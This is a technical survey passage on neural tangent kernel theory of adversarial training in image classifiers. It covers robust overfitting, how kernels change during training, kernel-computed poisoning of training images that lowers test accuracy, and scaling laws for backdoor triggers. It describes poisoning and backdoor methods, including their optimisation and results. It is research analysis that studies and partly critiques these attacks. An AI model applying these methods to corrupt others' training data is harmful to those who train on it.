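
f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 (I − exp(−K(X, X) Ξ(t))) Y

where Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix with entries

Ξ_i(t) = ∫_0^t exp(η_i(τ) G_i S) dτ

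This is the kernel predictor, except that each training input has its own training time instead of the shared time t. If the attack doubles an input's error throughout training, that input's training time is 2t.

The formula is exact only if the factors of different inputs keep the same ratios throughout training. Otherwise the matrices K(X, X) Ξ′(t) at different times don't commute, and the solution isn't a single matrix exponential.

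It also implies that if all the clocks agree, the adversarially trained network is identical to an ordinarily trained one at a later time. At infinite width, G_i depends only on the length of the input, so the clocks agree whenever the inputs have equal length and the attacker uses the same strength on all of them. With mirrored initialisation, every G_i is zero and the attack has no effect.

These consequences follow from the frozen slope, which leaves the attacker only the gradient of f_0 to exploit. The kernel attack by Tsilivis and Kempe instead exploits the gradient that comes from fitting the data. Fu and Wang justify the simplification by letting the input dimension go to infinity along with the widths. In their scaling, the norms of the inputs then grow so large that the perturbation is negligible by comparison, and the mixed kernel becomes the ordinary one.

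### Why long training cancels the attacks

As t grows, the effective training time for every example goes to infinity and the exponential term vanishes, leaving K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 Y, the same function that ordinary training produces. Fu and Wang call this AT degeneration (AT for adversarial training) and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. On their account, early stopping helps because it preserves the differences between the examples' effective training times.

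The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. In the simplified equations, training only adds multiples of the kernel functions K(x, x_i), where each x_i is a clean training input. Only one combination of these fits all the clean labels, so any training that ends with zero clean error ends at the same function, even though the attacks change the functions it passes through on the way.

The simplified attacker is also responsible for the degenerate solution. Its search starts at the clean input, where the gradient of the squared loss is proportional to the error. Once the network fits that input exactly, the gradient is zero and the attacker leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who starts from a random point within a budget would still find errors nearby, and training would continue to correct them. In the two-point example, the degenerate solution outputs 0.73 at the first attacked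 point, so training against the original 15-degree attack would continue.

The order of the limits also leaves a gap. The proof that wide networks follow the simplified equations covers any fixed training time, but the degeneration result concerns infinite training time.

### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang turn their formula into Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks. They treat the diagonal entries of Ξ as adjustable numbers, one for each training image and class, instead of deriving Ξ from an attack. They split the data into validation images and images that define the kernel predictor. They attack the validation images with PGD and adjust the entries by gradient descent to reduce the squared loss on the attacked images.

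Their main experiments use 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the full test set. Adv-NTK sets aside 2,000 of the training images for validation. They compare Adv-NTK with the plain kernel predictor and with adversarially trained finite networks, using fully connected and convolutional architectures of 3 to 10 layers. They ran similar experiments on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, in per cent.

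| Architecture | Budget | Finite network, adversarial training | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 4/255 | 30.64 | 9.93 | 27.35 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 8/255 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 4/255 | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 8/255 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 4/255 | 18.29 | 5.01 | 29.31 |
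| Convolutional, 3 layers | 8/255 | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 4/255 | 10.00 | 16.02 | 26.61 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 8/255 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

Adv-NTK is clearly more robust than the plain kernel in every case. Its comparison with finite networks is less favourable than it looks, because the deepest finite networks, with a robust accuracy of exactly 10%, did no better than guessing. The finite networks' figures also come from the end of training, after robust overfitting, and Adv-NTK did not beat the best network found during training.

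The results show that a predictor with a fixed kernel can be moderately robust on photographs, but they are weaker evidence for the account of robust overfitting. With 10,000 images and ten classes, Adv-NTK fits 100,000 numbers directly to attacked validation images, and those numbers need not resemble the clocks that adversarial training would produce. The plain kernel in the comparison corresponds to infinite training time, so some of the gain may come from stopping early rather than from separate clocks. Adding a kernel predictor stopped at a time chosen on the same attacked validation images would distinguish the two effects.

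Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train kernel predictors against an attacker whose effect doesn't vanish at fitted points. This attacker moves the feature vector φ(x) by up to a distance δ instead of moving the input. The worst squared loss then has an exact formula:

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the predictor's weight vector on those features. Even if f fits the label exactly, the loss is still δ²‖f‖², so training always favours a smoother function. The loss is also an upper bound on the damage from any input perturbation that moves the features by at most δ. For the two-layer ReLU kernel and inputs of length 1, δ = 0.2 covers every rotation of the input by up to 0.1 radians. Ribeiro and colleagues work out such budgets for standard kernels like the Gaussian, not for the NTK.

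### Robust overfitting in real networks

The kernel account fits some of what happens in practice. In most of the five-layer finite networks that Fu and Wang trained, robust test accuracy rose quickly and then declined slowly, as it would if the network were drifting towards the ordinary solution.

Degeneration doesn't explain what happens on the training set during robust overfitting. A degenerated network would be as fragile as an ordinarily trained one even on its training images, but robust training accuracy keeps rising. Real networks learn to resist attacks on the training images in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. The simplified equations can't describe this because their attacker stops attacking each image once the network has fitted it.

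Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation based on feature learning. They trained 60 robust models for each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for training images that all 60 models misclassified when the models' robust test accuracy was highest. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. In their theory, a network that can't represent the robust features of these images memorises noise in them instead, and this noise eventually overwhelms the robust features the network has learned. A teacher network whose predictions on these images are uncertain provides softer labels, which suppress the effect.

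The theory is also simplified, since its two-layer network cannot, by construction, detect one of the two robust features. But it allows some images to be harder than others for a given architecture to learn robustly, whereas in Fu and Wang's closed form, the network eventually fits every training image and the attack affects only how quickly.

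## How the kernel of a finite network changes during training

Lee and Chung explain robust overfitting through feature learning, which a fixed kernel leaves out. Researchers can measure how much it leaves out by computing a network's empirical NTK from its weights at different points in training. In ordinary deep networks this kernel changes a great deal, mostly in the first few epochs, and adversarial training produces a different kernel from standard training.

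### Measuring the change

K_t is the empirical NTK computed from the weights at time t. A network with ten outputs has one kernel per output, and researchers usually average the ten. They compute the Gram matrix for only a few hundred images, because each entry requires the gradients of a whole deep network.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare two Gram matrices A and B by their kernel distance:

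S(A, B) = 1 − Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it can't exceed 1 for Gram matrices. Ignoring scale makes sense because multiplying a fixed kernel by a constant changes how fast a network learns but not the function it ends with. The kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at two nearby times, divided by the time between them.

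Tsilivis and Kempe also track how much of the spectrum the largest eigenvalues hold. With the n eigenvalues in descending order, the share of the top p is

(λ_1² + … + λ_p²) / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²)

Researchers also use the alignment Y · KY / (‖Y‖² ‖K‖), which, unlike the previous two measures, depends on the labels Y. It is high when Y lies along eigenvectors of the kernel K with large eigenvalues.

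The earlier example with two inputs 60 degrees apart shows how the measures differ. Its Gram matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Suppose training a deeper network with this starting kernel changes the 1/6 to −1/6. The kernel distance is then 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 80% of the spectrum before and after training, but its eigenvector changes from giving the two inputs the same sign to giving them opposite signs. If the inputs have opposite labels, the alignment doubles from 0.45 to 0.89, and the network now learns the labels twice as fast.

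### Standard training

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) for 200 epochs. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then slowly at a roughly constant rate. To test how much this change helped, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and trained only that. After three or four epochs of normal training, the linearised network made at most a third as many errors as one linearised at the start. After 30 to 90 epochs, it matched the fully trained network.

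Large learning rates don't fully explain the gap between normal and linearised training. When Fort and colleagues continued normal training at a very low learning rate, it still beat linearised training if the switch came in the first few epochs. At this width, the network departs from its initial linear approximation even with tiny training steps.

The kernel changes mainly along one direction, towards the labels the network is trained on. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small convolutional network to tell the groups apart. During training, a growing share of the label vector for 10,000 images lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors. In a second test, they used the signs of the initial kernel's 500th eigenvector as labels, and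 the kernel's alignment with that pattern grew far more than its alignment with any other.

The kernel's change during training speeds up fitting, but it doesn't always improve accuracy on new images. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on labels from the 400th eigenvector, the final kernel fitted the training set much faster than the initial one but had much lower test accuracy. On the two groups of real classes, the change greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. This benefit appeared mostly with large training sets, because a network can fit a small one while staying close to its starting weights.

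More recent measurements link the kernel's turning to the learning rate. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With larger learning rates, the final kernel and its top eigenvectors aligned more closely with the labels. In such training, the kernel's largest eigenvalue rises to the threshold above which gradient descent becomes unstable, then oscillates around it. In the fully connected network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the eigenvalue was falling, but rose very little or even fell while the eigenvalue was rising. The guarantee by Lee's group for wide networks requires a learning rate below nearly the same threshold, so these networks train at the edge of the range the linear theory covers.

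The kernel still changes during the slow phase, so this phase isn't lazy training either. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that after about 2,000 steps the kernel keeps moving but stays within a narrow cone of directions. Its distance from an earlier kernel first grows and then levels off. When they switched to linearised training at various points in a 10,000-step run, later switches generally gave better test accuracy, even well after step 2,000. Changes that look minor by kernel distance can therefore still affect test accuracy. They also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing throughout and training showed no visible split into two phases.

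Extra width doesn't necessarily stop the kernel from changing, because the change also depends on the loss. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that under cross-entropy loss, the kernel of any finite-width network eventually moves away from the infinite-width kernel if training never stops. Larger outputs can always reduce cross-entropy further, so the weights keep moving, whereas under squared loss they can come to rest once the outputs equal the labels and the loss is zero. For a fixed training time, the kernel of a wide enough network can still stay close to the infinite-width kernel, so the theorem matters mainly for very long training.

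### Adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe compared standard and adversarial training on small convolutional networks, with three layers for MNIST and six convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. They trained each network once on clean images and once against 20-step PGD with the same budgets as in their transfer experiment. Each run lasted 200 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Throughout training, they tracked the kernel on a single batch of 300 or 250 images.

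Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it rotated further and settled after a few epochs. The standard kernel kept growing late in training and ended up orders of magnitude larger than the adversarial kernel. The top 20 eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of the adversarial kernel than of the standard one. The top eigenvectors of the adversarial kernel rotated about as much as the whole kernel, whereas in standard training they rotated less than the whole kernel.

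Tsilivis and Kempe think the smaller kernel makes sense because its entries measure how similar two images are to the network, and a robust network should not readily treat images as similar. Some of the difference may come only from the scale of the outputs. Multiplying a network's output by 10 multiplies its kernel by 100, so a network with more confident outputs can have a far larger kernel even if it treats the same images as similar.

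They interpret the larger top-20 share as a sign that adversarial training makes the network depend more on robust features. This relies on their earlier finding that the robust features of fixed kernels mostly have large eigenvalues. They didn't measure the robustness of the learned kernel's features, so the interpretation is plausible but untested.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern in ResNet-18. Standard and adversarial training each brought the kernel close to its final form within about 30 epochs, and the two final kernels differed. When they switched from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but only a little compared with its initial change. The kernel from standard training is thus much closer to the adversarial one than the initial kernel is.

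Their finding that the kernel's effective rank is higher under adversarial training is compatible with Tsilivis and Kempe's result, although the two seem to conflict. The effective rank is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and n if all n are equal, so a higher value suggests a more even spectrum rather than a more concentrated one. But kernels with the same share of the total in their top 20 eigenvalues can have different effective ranks. For example, the top 20 account for the whole sum both in a kernel with 20 equal eigenvalues and no other nonzero ones, which has an effective rank of 20, and in a kernel with only one nonzero eigenvalue, which has an effective rank of 1.

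Li and colleagues found that the difference in effective rank doesn't last. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, hardly moved until epoch 100, and changed sharply again once the learning rate dropped. From then on, networks trained on clean images had similar effective ranks to those trained against PGD, so the measure doesn't indicate robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe could not have seen this second phase because they kept the learning rate constant, and neither could Loo, whose runs ended at epoch 100. Whether the kernel of an adversarially trained network stops changing permanently therefore depends on the learning rate schedule.

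Training also changes what the kernel's features look like. Loo and colleagues searched for images whose gradient features matched each kernel's top eigenvectors. The images looked like noise for the initial kernel, showed some edges of objects after standard training, and clearly resembled particular classes after adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe found recognisable patterns in fixed kernels, but they plotted gradients at real photographs instead of constructing images from scratch.

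### Freezing the kernel partway through training

If the kernel settles early, the rest of training might be close to kernel regression with the settled kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by linearising their CIFAR-10 network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, then continuing adversarial training on the linear model. Training didn't collapse, but it stagnated compared with the full network. The earlier they linearised, the wider the gap between clean and robust accuracy. They presented this as a small study and did not analyse it further.

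Loo and colleagues did this much more thoroughly. They first trained a ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs on either clean images or PGD adversarial examples with an l∞ budget of 4/255. They then froze the kernel and trained the linearised network for another 100 epochs.

The kernel predictor's formula shows what the second stage can learn. Suppose the freeze happens at time s, when the network computes f_s and has kernel K_s. With squared loss, the linearised network after a further time t is

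f(x) = f_s(x) + K_s(x, X) K_s(X, X)^-1 (I − exp(−ct K_s(X, X))) (Y − f_s(X))

The first term, f_s, is what the network had already learned, and the second corrects its remaining errors. If f_s already fits the training labels, the second stage changes nothing. To isolate the kernel's contribution, Loo and colleagues also ran a centred version that drops f_s. This version starts from zero output and learns all the labels again using K_s, so the first stage affects the result only through the kernel.

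They also froze the running averages in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activations, because changing these averages would change the kernel. The table gives the centred networks' percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under PGD.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Second-stage training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | Clean | 34.11 | 0.00 |
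| Random initial weights | Adversarial | 10.46 | 6.27 |
| 100 epochs of clean training | Clean | 85.06 | 41.41 |
| 100 epochs of clean training | Adversarial | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| 10 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 81.73 | 62.09 |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 79.65 | 55.46 |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23 | 57.50 |

For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the full network gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy. A classifier that used the frozen kernel of an adversarially trained network, and trained only on clean images in its second stage, was slightly more robust than that network. A kernel taken after ten epochs did even better, which suggests that training adversarially for a short time, freezing the kernel and finishing on clean images could reduce computation. Linearised training takes about twice as much computation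 as clean training, but much less than adversarial training.

The pattern held on CIFAR-100, where the adversarial kernel with clean second-stage training raised robust accuracy from 24.42% to 27.35%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 49.15% with this method and 35.80% with ordinary adversarial training. That gap overstates the benefit, because the comparison network had trained past its best epoch and lost accuracy to robust overfitting.

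### Why a standard network doesn't use its robust kernel

The most surprising rows concern the kernel from clean training. The network that produced it had practically no robust accuracy, yet a centred classifier on the same kernel reached 41%, again without seeing an attack. Loo and colleagues explain this by the order in which a network learns. Under gradient flow with squared loss, its final output at x is

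f_T(x) = f_0(x) − c ∫_0^T Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i) dt

The kernel at each point in training contributes to what the network learns, weighted by the errors that remain at that point. Most of the fitting happens with the early kernels, when errors are large, so little error remains by the time the kernel has become more robust. In the reported measurements, the correction that linearised training added had become very small by about epoch 30.

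Their transfer tests are consistent with this. They computed adversarial examples on networks whose kernels were frozen at different epochs, then tested those examples on the fully trained network. For standard training, the examples transferred best when the kernel came from around epoch 15, and somewhat less well when it came from a later epoch. The trained network's weaknesses thus resemble those of its earlier kernels more than those of its final one.

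### How reliable the robust accuracies are

The 76% figure needs a stronger test. It is 24 points above ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, and Loo and colleagues offer only tentative explanations, for example that separating feature learning from robust fitting makes training more stable. They tested robustness only with PGD, which they note was developed for ordinary networks and has not been shown to work well against centred or linearised ones. The true robust accuracy may therefore be lower. The 41% figure is also unstable, with a spread of almost 10 points over three runs.

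Loo and colleagues conclude from a follow-up experiment that the kernel must stay frozen to keep all of its robustness. They started from the kernel after ten epochs of adversarial training and replaced linearised training with ordinary gradient descent on the centred network, f − f_s. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%, although the kernel moved by a distance of only 0.014 at the lower of two learning rates. When they kept linearised training but let the batch normalisation averages change, robust accuracy fell to 19% and clean accuracy to 31%, with a kernel distance of only 0.0012.

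These numbers also show that a small kernel distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The distance compares kernel values between a few hundred unperturbed or mildly perturbed images, while an attack exploits how the kernel varies as one image changes. Li and colleagues likewise found that batch normalisation matters more for robustness than for clean accuracy. Removing the stored averages hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered robust test accuracy.

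### Cheaper adversarial training

Li and colleagues used their kernel measurements to save training time. They compared kernels from several training methods and found that they stayed similar until the first cut in the learning rate, then diverged. If the early kernel is much the same whether the network trains on clean or attacked images, the early epochs can use clean images. An epoch took 25 seconds on clean images, compared with 90 seconds with ten-step PGD.

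They tested this on CIFAR-10 with TE, a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Clean epochs before adversarial training | Time (seconds) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.93 | 55.17 | 50.50 |
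| 100 | 11,500 | 81.23 | 54.16 | 49.02 |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.43 | 52.82 | 47.20 |
| 150 | 8,250 | 77.27 | 49.37 | 43.60 |

Switching from clean to adversarial training at epoch 100 cuts training time by more than a third and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points. Switching at epoch 140 halves the time but lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, which is more than the paper's claim of no sacrifice suggests. Switching at epoch 150, when the learning rate is cut for the second time, is clearly too late. These results are good practical evidence that the first phase of kernel learning is largely interchangeable between clean and adversarial training, and the evidence doesn't depend on PGD alone.

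A second application concerns catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe saw a trace of this in the kernel's spectrum on MNIST, where the top eigenvalues had a smaller share under FGSM training than under standard training. Li and colleagues suspected that one-step attacks leave a common pattern in the images, which the network learns as a shortcut. To test this, they gave all images in a batch the same random crop or flip during TE training. The network then lost its robustness in a similar way, and its kernel came to resemble that of the FGSM-trained network. Adding different noise to each image prevented the collapse under FGSM training.

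### What a later kernel can and can't predict

The kernel attack that fooled wide two-layer networks fails on ResNet-18. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the initial kernel didn't transfer to the trained network at all, whether it had standard or adversarial training. An attacker who knows only the architecture and the data therefore can't rely on the kernel at initialisation. However, their initial-kernel classifier reached only 34% clean accuracy after 100 epochs of gradient descent. The lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues also failed to fit their training data, so solving the kernel regression exactly might produce a better classifier and somewhat better attacks.

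Linearised networks from later epochs did much better, and their adversarial examples transferred about as well as those from the ordinary network at the same stage. This is partly unavoidable because, late in training, f_s accounts for most of the linearised network's output, so attacking the linearised network is almost the same as attacking the network itself. Examples from the centred version, which relies on the kernel alone, were far less effective.

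Computing a later kernel also requires the trained weights, and anyone who has those can run a white-box attack directly. The later kernel is useful for analysis because, once it is frozen, the rest of training is linear in the weights, so theorists can apply results about fixed kernels to a model that classifies photographs well.

Those results then describe only one network, because the later kernel depends on the training run. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with the images in different random orders. The earlier they made the copies, the further apart the final kernels were. Li and colleagues drew starting weights from different distributions, and the trained networks had similar accuracy but different kernels. The kernel explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained from different random seeds assumed that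 the networks share one kernel. That assumption fails for deep networks, at least as measured by kernel distance, but their kernels may still agree in the directions that an attack exploits.

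## Kernel-computed changes to training data, tested on deep networks

Changes to training images computed from a fixed kernel lower the test accuracy of deep networks, although adversarial examples computed from a network's initial kernel did not fool a trained ResNet-18. In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) added small perturbations to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified as few as 33% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 92% after training on the originals.

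The method is for people who publish images and don't want others to train models on them. The perturbed images still look normal to people. The owner can't know which network someone will train, so the perturbations have to work on any network.

### Removing the inner training loop

An attack on a test input leaves the trained model fixed. Here the model depends on the perturbations, because it learns from them. Write P for the perturbations of the training inputs X, with labels Y, and let X_v and Y_v be clean held-out images and their labels. The attacker solves

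maximise L(f(X_v; θ*), Y_v) over all P within the budget

where θ* minimises L(f(X + P; θ), Y)

The second line is a training run nested inside the first. To compute how a small change in P affects the held-out loss, the attacker has to differentiate through every step of that run, then train again after each update of P. Yuan and Wu report that DeepConfuse, an earlier method that trains a classifier and a perturbation-making network against each other, took five to seven days on CIFAR-10.

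The kernel predictor replaces the inner run with a formula:

f_t(X_v) = K(X_v, X + P) K(X + P, X + P)^-1 (I − exp(−ct K(X + P, X + P))) Y

The kernel's prediction formula contains no weights, so the attacker can differentiate the held-out loss with respect to the training-data perturbation P. Yuan and Wu take ten steps along the sign of this gradient and clip P to the budget after each. Every step changes the Gram matrix, so they recompute its inverse and exponential and differentiate through both. Tsilivis and Kempe's attack on test inputs avoids this because it doesn't change the training set.

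### Results on ResNet and DenseNet

Yuan and Wu used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 2,600 ImageNet photographs of two classes, bulbuls and jellyfish, with l∞ budgets of 0.3, 8/255 and 0.1 respectively. They computed the perturbations from two kernels, one for a five-layer fully connected network and one for a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The target networks included ResNet-18 and the deeper image classifier DenseNet-121. They trained both on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that started at 0.1. These conditions are far from those the formula assumes.

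The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker chooses t, the training time in the formula. The fully connected target has the same design as the fully connected kernel, but with finite width.

| Target network | Kernel | No attack | t = 1 | t = 64 | t = 4,096 | t = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 49.57 | 36.05 | 32.57 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
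| ResNet-18 | Fully connected | 91.92 | 39.72 | 36.53 | 39.68 | 89.90 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 91.92 | 34.74 | 34.92 | 52.51 | 81.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | Fully connected | 92.71 | 46.50 | 42.59 | 47.36 | 90.82 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 92.71 | 43.54 | 40.02 | 59.57 | 83.16 |

The perturbations clearly affect networks outside the lazy regime, though the effect was weaker on the two ImageNet classes. There, ResNet-18 still reached at least 76.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the attack worked only when the assumed training time was short. A kernel isn't essential for such attacks, since DeepConfuse uses a finite network and lowered the accuracy of DenseNet-121 to 55.0% and of ResNet-18 to 41.1%.

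The attack also has to perturb nearly all of the training data. When Yuan and Wu perturbed only part of it, the target networks learned from the unchanged data and lost much less accuracy.

### The assumed training time

The infinite-time attack computed from the fully connected kernel hardly affects ResNet-18. It is also weak against the fully connected network that the kernel was built to match, so the ResNet-18 result doesn't show that the kernel describes the early part of a deep network's training better than the end. Yuan and Wu attribute the attack's weakness to early stopping. In their simulation with the kernel predictor, the infinite-time attack does the most harm after a million steps, and practical training ends long before that. The best t was generally small for convolutional targets and large for fully connected ones, probably because convolutional networks learn from images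 more efficiently.

The choice of t also changes what the perturbations look like. Short times give smooth, simple patterns and long times give fine-grained ones. The formula suggests why. When t is very small, I − exp(−ctK) is about ctK, which cancels the inverse and leaves

f_t(x) ≈ ct Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i + p_i)

where p_i is the perturbation of training image i. Take two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, and suppose that the kernel is roughly proportional to the inner product of the images. All the outputs are still close to zero, so every held-out image counts about equally, and the most damaging choice is

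p_i = −y_i ε sign(μ_+ − μ_−)

where μ_+ and μ_− are the average held-out images of the two classes. Every image in a class gets the same perturbation, which moves it towards the other class.

A network trained on such images can learn the labels from the added pattern alone. In clean test images, that pattern can make the network predict the wrong class, so it can do worse than guessing. On MNIST, the fully connected network's accuracy fell to 1.2%, against 10% for guessing. The budget of 0.3 can shift the difference between two class averages by up to 0.6 at each pixel, which is often large enough to reverse the difference.

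This calculation covers only the shortest training times, when the best perturbation for one image doesn't depend on the other training images. At t = 4,096, the other images matter a great deal. Yuan and Wu divide the training set into blocks and compute the perturbations for each block separately. With the fully connected kernel, ResNet-18's accuracy was 89.8% with one image per block, 49.6% with 1,000 and 39.7% with 4,000.

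### The shortcut explanation

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, offer an explanation that doesn't need the NTK. They labelled each perturbation with the class of its image and tried to classify the perturbations without the images. A linear model fitted 100% of Yuan and Wu's perturbations, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Perturbations from three other methods were almost as easy to separate. On this account, networks learn the added patterns as a shortcut because the label is easier to predict from them than from the content of the picture.

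To test whether simple patterns are enough, they made some without using any network or image. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, and enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. This took a few seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these patterns added reached only 13.5% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 33.3% for Yuan and Wu's attack. The patterns had an l2 length of about 1.3, below the maximum of about 1.7 that the l∞ budget of 8/255 allows. When the coordinates were not enlarged into patches, random crops and flips during training made the patterns ineffective.

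Some attacks of this kind work even though their perturbations are not linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule determines each pixel value from its neighbours. A linear model fitted only 39.6% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fitted of the clean images, yet ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached just 13.8% test accuracy.

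Their results for Yuan and Wu's attack, though, strongly support the shortcut explanation. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images, then removed from all the images the ten directions (out of 3,072) that the classifier used, one per class. A new ResNet-18 then reached 82.2% accuracy, up from 40.8%, so most of the damage came from those ten directions. The same removal lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.4% to 90.2%.

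The poisoned network had learned ordinary features alongside the shortcut, but its last layer had not learned to rely on them. Retraining only that layer on 5,000 clean images gave an accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random internal layers.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong confirmed several of these weaknesses. A linear classifier fitted 99.8% of the perturbed images themselves, so someone without the clean originals can detect the attack. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 restored a VGG-19 to 83.4% accuracy, close to the roughly 85% it reaches on clean data. With ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 55.3% on Yuan and Wu's images but only 30.8% on images with error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss so far that little seems left to learn.

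Shortcuts also explain why the perturbed training images affect ResNet-18 even though adversarial examples from its initial kernel don't. An adversarial example must exploit a weakness that the network already has, so the attacker needs an accurate model of the trained function. A perturbed training set creates the weakness, because the network learns the pattern during training. The attacker therefore only has to use the kernel to find a pattern that many networks will learn.

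The success on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 is thus weak evidence that the NTK describes these networks. Consistent with this, the fully connected kernel did almost as well against ResNet-18 as the convolutional one, although Yuan and Wu point out that very wide convolutional networks without pooling behave much like fully connected ones. A more demanding test would be to use the kernel to predict which wrong class the network assigns to each clean test image.

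### Poisoning with frozen and learned features

A recent analysis goes further and suggests that feature learning can make poisoned data more harmful. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger pattern of strength α to a fraction π of one class and relabels those examples, so that the trained model misclassifies any input with the trigger. For a fixed success rate and small π, they find

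α ∝ π^(−1/2) with frozen features

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with learned features

If there are a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong when the features are frozen, but only about 3.2 times as strong when they are learned.

The difference comes from how each model detects the trigger. With frozen features, the model is in effect linear. The poisoned examples add a component along the trigger to its weights, with size proportional to πα, so a trigger of strength α changes the output by about πα². A model that learns features can also develop a unit that responds to the square of the trigger's strength. This unit's weight grows as πα² and its input as α², so its effect on the output grows as πα⁴.

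The proof assumes a single quadratic unit that already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. Most of the tests on image data use random points drawn with the means and covariances of real images instead of the images themselves. But when Seddik and Seddik trained one network in both regimes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the feature-learning version again needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction they tried.

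These scaling laws don't apply directly to Yuan and Wu's attack, which keeps the labels and perturbs every training image. But they show that an attack can succeed against a feature-learning network because the network departs from its initial kernel. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* uses the NTK to design the poisoned examples for a backdoor, which succeeds on deep networks, possibly for the same reason.

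### The cost of the kernel at scale

Yuan and Wu used blocks to limit memory and computation. In double precision, a Gram matrix takes 20 GB for 50,000 images and about 13 TB for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. An attack on the training data also requires the derivative of each entry with respect to the pixels of both its images. Storing these derivatives for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 120 TB. Automatic differentiation adds them up without storing them all, but still has to process every entry at each step.

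Computing the kernel's entries can be harder than storing them. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* that computing the empirical NTK of a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet would take at least 4.2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. They say this is why robustness studies such as Tsilivis and Kempe's have been limited to small models.

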